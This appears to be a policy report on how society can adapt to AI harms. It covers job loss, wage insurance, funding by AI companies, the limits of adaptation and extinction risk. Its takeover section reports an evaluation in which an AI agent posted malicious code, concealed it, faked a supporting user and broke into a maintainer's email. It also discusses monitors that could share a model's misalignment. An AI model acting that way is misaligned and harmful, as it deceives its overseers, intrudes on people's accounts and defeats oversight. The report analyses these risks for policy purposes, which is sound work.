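If AI takes over a large share of people's work, adaptation means helping them find other jobs or live without work. Politicians of all parties like retraining, but its record is mixed. In a large US experiment in the early 2010s, officials offered some job seekers money for training on top of the usual job-search help. Two and a half years later, they were earning no more than those who received only the usual help.

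Training for specific employers or industries does better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in 2022 and found that the programmes raised earnings by 14–39% in the year after training. But they select their applicants carefully, and might do less for the average displaced worker. They also depend on knowing which jobs will last. One of the most successful, Per Scholas, has trained people for IT support, which AI might take over.

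Wage insurance avoids this problem by letting workers choose their next job and covering part of the pay cut. The United States had such a scheme for people aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Because wage insurance starts when people find work, which is when unemployment benefit stops, it gives them a reason to accept a lower-paid job sooner.

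Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit for US wage insurance. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, a more generous supplement had only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs, so the American result may not hold everywhere. The US scheme closed to new applicants in 2022, when Congress did not renew the trade programme that included it.

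Retraining and wage insurance help only if there are other jobs to take. If AI permanently reduces the number of jobs or lowers wages, people will need lasting income support. US unemployment insurance normally ends after about six months, and fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive it. The best evidence on longer support comes from a trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. That reduction is modest when jobs are plentiful and would matter even less if jobs were scarce.

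Current programmes for workers are mostly small or indirect. The British government will spend £10 million a year studying how AI changes jobs. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) describes a larger fund that trains staff and helps businesses adopt AI. Faster adoption may make Britain richer, but it could bring forward some job losses.

### Who is paying?

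The largest sum anyone has promised for preparing society for AI is $25 billion, from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The money is for both health research and what the Foundation calls "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* does not divide the sum between the two, and says it will be spent "in the years ahead". The Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in the first year, which The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes as an early part of the $25 billion.

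The resilience grants are much smaller. In mid-2026 Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of them, about 0.5% of the $25 billion, and would give details soon. At the start of October, that essay was still the latest news of the programme on the Foundation's home page. The Foundation had moved faster on health, announcing $100 million in grants in April and over $125 million more in September, when *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named some of the projects.

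Some of the resilience money will also go to mitigation. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety", which means making models truthful and keeping them under human control. Because model safety is mitigation, the $130 million can't count as adaptation spending until the Foundation says how much goes to each area.

In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (May 2026), Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for the economic transition to AI. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Foundation commits initial $250M to grants and partnerships* (2026), this will pay for better data on jobs, pilots of retraining and wage insurance, and research on sharing the gains from AI. The money can pay for useful experiments, but only governments can afford a safety net. If it all went to wage insurance at the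 old US maximum of $10,000 per worker, it would cover 25,000 workers. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health research and AI resilience | A commitment over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | AI resilience, including model safety | Grants still being finalised in mid-2026 |
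| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Economic transition | An initial commitment |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cyber defence of essential services | Subsidised products, training and support |
| UK government | £165 million | Biosecurity | Public money |
| UK government | £120 million | AI Security Institute | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Credits, model access and support |

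The AI Security Institute mostly tests models, which helps with both mitigation and adaptation. A regulator can use the results to restrict a model, and a hospital can use them to decide what to prepare for. In 2024 it also set aside £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand AI's effects, much less than the £120 million it is now due to receive.

The amounts look small beside the possible losses. The British government spent more than £300 billion responding to COVID-19. Its £165 million for biosecurity would be worth paying if it removed a 1-in-1,800 chance of another bill that size, even without counting the deaths it might prevent. This doesn't show whether another £165 million would achieve as much, but a government that took the danger seriously would be trying to answer that question.

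### Will people adapt anyway?

Official programmes matter less if people adapt on their own. *Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog essay, argues that forecasters keep assuming society won't react to new dangers. Its author bought beans and hand sanitiser in Helsinki in early March 2020, convinced that nobody else would react to the coming pandemic. A week later the bean shelf was empty, and soon whole countries shut down. The essay predicts that people will likewise stop trusting unverified videos, ignore clever arguments from strangers' AI systems and secure their accounts once attacks become common. Much of AI's harm would then be the cost and inconvenience of these precautions.

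The more lurid forecasts underestimate how quickly businesses and households react when the danger is visible and they can protect themselves cheaply. But even in the Covid-19 pandemic, delay led to many deaths. The UK's official inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, nearly half the total. Governments also forget to maintain their preparations after a crisis. The United States handed out much of its national stockpile of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and didn't replace them, so it ran short in 2020.

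Workers can adapt even more slowly. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s still had lower employment in 2019. People there knew what had happened, but many couldn't afford to move or couldn't sell their houses.

Self-interest motivates preparation least in biosecurity. A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the checks and annoys some customers, while nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. Public alarm won't change that without a law or a subsidy. Adaptation by default is therefore most plausible for deepfakes and scams, and least plausible for engineered viruses, where one failure could kill millions.

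The essay concedes that people may fail to adapt if an AI capability is secret, sudden and controlled by only a few. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it at least announced what the model could do. If a company kept such a capability secret, everyone else would not know they needed to respond to it.

### When developers fund the defences

It seems fair for AI companies to pay for society's defences, since they profit from creating the need, but much of what they offer is their own product. OpenAI's £100 million for the British biosecurity lab consists entirely of computing and model credits, which cost the company less to provide than the same amount in cash. Its $1 billion for cyber defence, announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, includes subsidised access to its models. Defenders need good models, and some couldn't get them in 2026. But credits can't buy masks or air filters,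 and a lab that builds its tools around free credits may become a paying customer when they run out.

The Foundation has a deeper conflict of interest because its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion. Anything that slows the company down shrinks the Foundation's budget. The Foundation would need unusual independence to fund research that might show OpenAI's best model should stay off the market.

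Medicine gives some idea of how much industry funding can matter. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that drug studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Careful design can limit the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, but had no authority over how they ran it. The researchers registered the main outcome they would measure before they began, and those who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI. Such safeguards protect a study's findings, but they can't correct a funder's choice of which studies and defences to pay for.

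Voluntary gifts also give companies no reason to build safer models. A levy could give them one if it rose with the dangerous abilities that independent testers found in their products, much as a carbon tax rises with emissions. An independent body could spend the money on whatever protects people best, including things no AI company sells, such as masks, air filters and wage insurance.

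## Which harms cannot be adapted to?

Masks, air filters and wage insurance help only if people survive the initial harm and still control the institutions that pay for these measures. Some harms remove both conditions, and a society that relied on adaptation alone could discover this too late. Climate scientists have studied this problem closely because warming has already pushed some people and ecosystems past the point where adaptation can protect them.

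### Soft and hard limits

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2022) defines a limit to adaptation as the point at which adapting can no longer protect someone's objectives from intolerable risks. The limit is soft if measures may exist but aren't currently available to the people at risk, and hard if no measure would work.

The IPCC has medium confidence that smallholder farmers in parts of Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America have reached soft limits to adaptation. A farmer facing longer droughts might be able to cope by digging a well or switching crops, but have no way to borrow the money to do so. The main constraints are money, institutions and policy, so richer places can adapt much more. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the country can afford the dikes and pumps that keep that land dry.

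Some warm-water coral reefs have reached a hard limit to adaptation. When the sea stays too hot for weeks, corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often starve. An IPCC (2022) fact sheet reports severe bleaching and declining coral around many small islands. People have tried to restore reefs by planting corals grown in nurseries, but nobody can cool reefs across a whole ocean without changing the climate. In July 2023, during a marine heatwave, a group that had been restoring Sombrero Reef in Florida for over a decade found all the corals there dead.

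Whether a limit is hard also depends on the objective. Moving people off an atoll that is being submerged is successful adaptation if the aim is to save their lives, but not if the aim is to let them stay.

Mechler (2020) argues that governments can try to extend a soft limit with money and new methods, but that people who have crossed a hard limit need financial, technical and legal support to deal with the loss. Governments that confuse the two may abandon farmers whom a loan would have saved, or pay for sea walls around an island that will run out of drinking water before the sea floods it.

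Mitigation affects which harms people can adapt to. Above 1.5°C of warming, scarce fresh water could become a hard limit for small islands, and by 3°C the IPCC expects hard limits on some ways of managing water in parts of Europe. Near such a limit, adaptation depends on cutting emissions, so mitigation and adaptation are no longer substitutes as they were in the cost model.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

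Extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves nobody to adapt. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the route to extinction into three stages: a catastrophe starts, grows to a global scale, and then kills the survivors or prevents them from ever recovering. Prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second, and resilience at the third. "Resilience" is used more narrowly here than elsewhere in this report, and means only what keeps humanity going after a global catastrophe, such as stored food and isolated communities. Prevention is mostly mitigation, while response and resilience are mostly adaptation.

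The probability of extinction from a given danger is then

p = c × g × e

where *c* is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If each is 0.1, the probability of extinction is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of them lowers it to 1 in 2,000.

The best use of money therefore depends on how cheaply people can halve each probability. The first halving usually costs least, because people start with the easiest measures. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion for each defence and the second costs $2 billion. Spending $3 billion on prevention alone buys two halvings, cutting the risk to 1 in 4,000. Dividing the money equally among the three defences buys three halvings, cutting the risk to 1 in 8,000. Someone with only $1 billion gains nothing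 by dividing it, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend defence in depth only when the total budget is fairly large.

They also make an exception for probabilities close to 1, which are very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and people can do little at that stage. Money should go to deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies for after an impact.

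The three defences are equally valuable only for avoiding extinction. They have different effects on smaller disasters.

| Measure | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Halve the chance that it starts | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance that it becomes global | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Halve the chance that it kills the survivors | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |

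At equal cost, prevention is the best choice for anyone who also cares about catastrophes that most people would survive.

### When one cause defeats every defence

The formula is true by definition, because *g* and *e* already take the earlier failures as given. The danger is in estimating how often each defence fails on its own and then multiplying the results. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge they did not consider interactions between defences, though they warn against one example, keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

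Suppose there is a 2% chance that a danger takes a form that defeats all three defences, and that otherwise each defence fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who studied the defences separately would find that each fails about 12% of the time and, by multiplying these rates, would estimate the risk of extinction at about 1 in 600. The true figure is about 1 in 48. Halving the ordinary failure rate of any single defence reduces the total risk by only about 2%. Halving the chance of a form that defeats all three reduces it by almost half, so most of the effort should go there.

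An intelligent opponent can be a common cause of this kind because, unlike an asteroid, it can study the defences and plan around them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this "agency risk" and note that a deliberate actor could anticipate people's plans for survival.

### AI takeover

In an AI takeover, as Paul Christiano defines it, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano pioneered training AI on human feedback, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026.

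Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for adaptation because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. By contrast, they have usually adapted when new technologies gave stronger tools to people who might misuse them.

The formula for extinction suggests why we might have to rely mostly on prevention. If AI systems became too powerful to stop, people's preparations would probably fail, so the probabilities at the later stages would be close to 1, as with the asteroid. Nearly all the useful effort would then go into keeping a takeover from starting, either by aligning AI systems or by not building the most powerful ones until developers know how to align them.

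Human supervision is the main alternative, but an AI system can attack the supervisors. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's account of a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult".

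In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. If they are right, the main protection will weaken as the models become more capable.

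Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rates safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so in the worst case, where misalignment is hidden and pervasive. Lower confidence makes sense when a single cause can defeat several defences. If a company uses copies of a model to monitor other copies, for example, pervasive misalignment would affect the monitors too.

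Christiano's forecasts are much more alarming than METR's assessment. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. A week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because METR was judging models that existed in July and Christiano was also considering future models. Nobody can calculate such a probability from past cases, so his figures are personal judgements. But even a tenth of his estimate would be very high by the standards of other industries. US regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

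A strong need for prevention doesn't make it feasible. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano expects progress to accelerate because AI itself contributes to it. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because the results would be easy to steal. If companies later slowed down for safety, a rival with stolen methods could race ahead, so better security is partly a precondition for a slowdown. Fixing their security might take six to 12 months. Constantin notes that Christiano admits few people share his view.

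### The case for relying on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that people will face machines they can't control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in charge of. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They respond to arguments like Hinton's that power matters rather than intelligence, and that people can limit how much of it they give to AI.

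They also expect society to have time to adapt. AI methods may improve suddenly, but organisations take much longer to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators can also step in when something goes wrong. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden plunge in US share prices, regulators introduced new rules that halt trading in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

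This is a good reason to avoid drastic restrictions on most uses of AI. It is less reassuring about takeover, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection against a problem that starts inside an AI company. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from its own internal use of its models than from its customers' use. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome they expect. They could be right about the median even if there were a 5% chance of takeover, which would be enough to justify a great deal of prevention.

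The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Restricting what an AI agent can access and keeping people able to shut it down would be useful whichever forecast is right. These measures work best on systems weak enough to contain, so they are a good way to deal with early failures, but they become a poor substitute for alignment as systems grow stronger.

### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another reason, which they consider easy to overlook, is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and even a dictator needs police officers who will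 follow orders.

If AI did most of this work, governments would need their citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to the public because they don't depend on its taxes. Competition would drive the change, because a company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Living standards might rise for years while people's influence declined, so there might be no obvious moment to object.

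This case is hard to classify because it leaves time to adapt but damages the institutions that would have to adapt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that such support can shift the burden elsewhere. If the government pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The best-known remedy for lost jobs could therefore worsen the loss of political influence.

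Norway offers some hope. It remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, probably in large part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. The comparison is limited, since Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay taxes on their wages. Still, it suggests that protections are most likely to last if people establish them early.

The time available may also be shorter than "gradual" implies. Suppose people's share of control over major decisions falls from 100% by five percentage points a year. They become alarmed at 60%, but can no longer reverse the trend once their share falls below 50%. The decline to 50% takes ten years, but people respond only in the last two, so a law that takes three years to pass and enforce would come too late. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the decline directly, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the share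 of major corporate decisions that AI makes. If such measurements led people to become alarmed at 80%, they would have six years to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might be interrupted, because people who were losing their jobs would still have votes for some time and could use them to restrict the technology. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies enriched by AI will use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. No past case could settle this, since no society has ever stopped needing most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

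### How to sort harms

Four questions help to show whether a society can rely on adaptation to deal with a particular harm.

**Can people undo the harm?** No policy can bring back the dead, so a harm counts as reversible here if society can recover what it needs to function. A town can rebuild after a flood, but the extinction of a species is permanent. Some harms are reversible only at first. For example, people who hand decisions to AI can take them back only while they still know how to make them.

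Adapting to a harm requires a warning that comes early enough to leave time to respond. Ten years is enough to stockpile masks but may be too short to move a city. People also have to recognise the warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, which leaves less time to act on any warning.

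Much successful adaptation has followed a disaster that a society survived and learned from. Bangladesh built most of its cyclone shelters after the 1970 cyclone, and France wrote its heat plan after the 2003 heat wave. Both disasters killed many people, but the countries could still prepare for the next one. A completed AI takeover would leave no such chance, though failed attempts by weaker systems could teach people a good deal.

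A harm is harder to adapt to when it damages the capacity to respond. After a local flood, help can come from elsewhere, but a severe pandemic makes doctors and nurses ill when they are most needed. Gradual disempowerment by AI would directly weaken voters and governments.

| Harm | Can people undo it? | Is there enough warning? | Can society survive the first case? | Will the capacity to respond last? |
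|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online scams | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Sea-level rise in a rich city | Not for centuries | Yes, decades | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly | Perhaps only weeks | Probably | Under great strain |
| Gradual disempowerment | Early on | Only if someone measures it | Yes, at first | It declines |
| AI takeover | Probably not | Unknown | Only if it fails | No |

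These answers are judgements, and the last two questions matter most. If a society wouldn't survive the first case of a harm, or would lose the ability to respond, it has to act before the harm occurs. By contrast, a rich city can live with an irreversible rise in sea level because it has the time and money to build defences. People can also manage with short warning if they have made general preparations, such as stockpiling masks.

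But prevention can also fail against harms that score badly. For the lowest atolls, some sea-level rise is already unavoidable, and no wall will keep it out. Their people need help to leave as well as deeper emission cuts, which can still save slightly higher islands.
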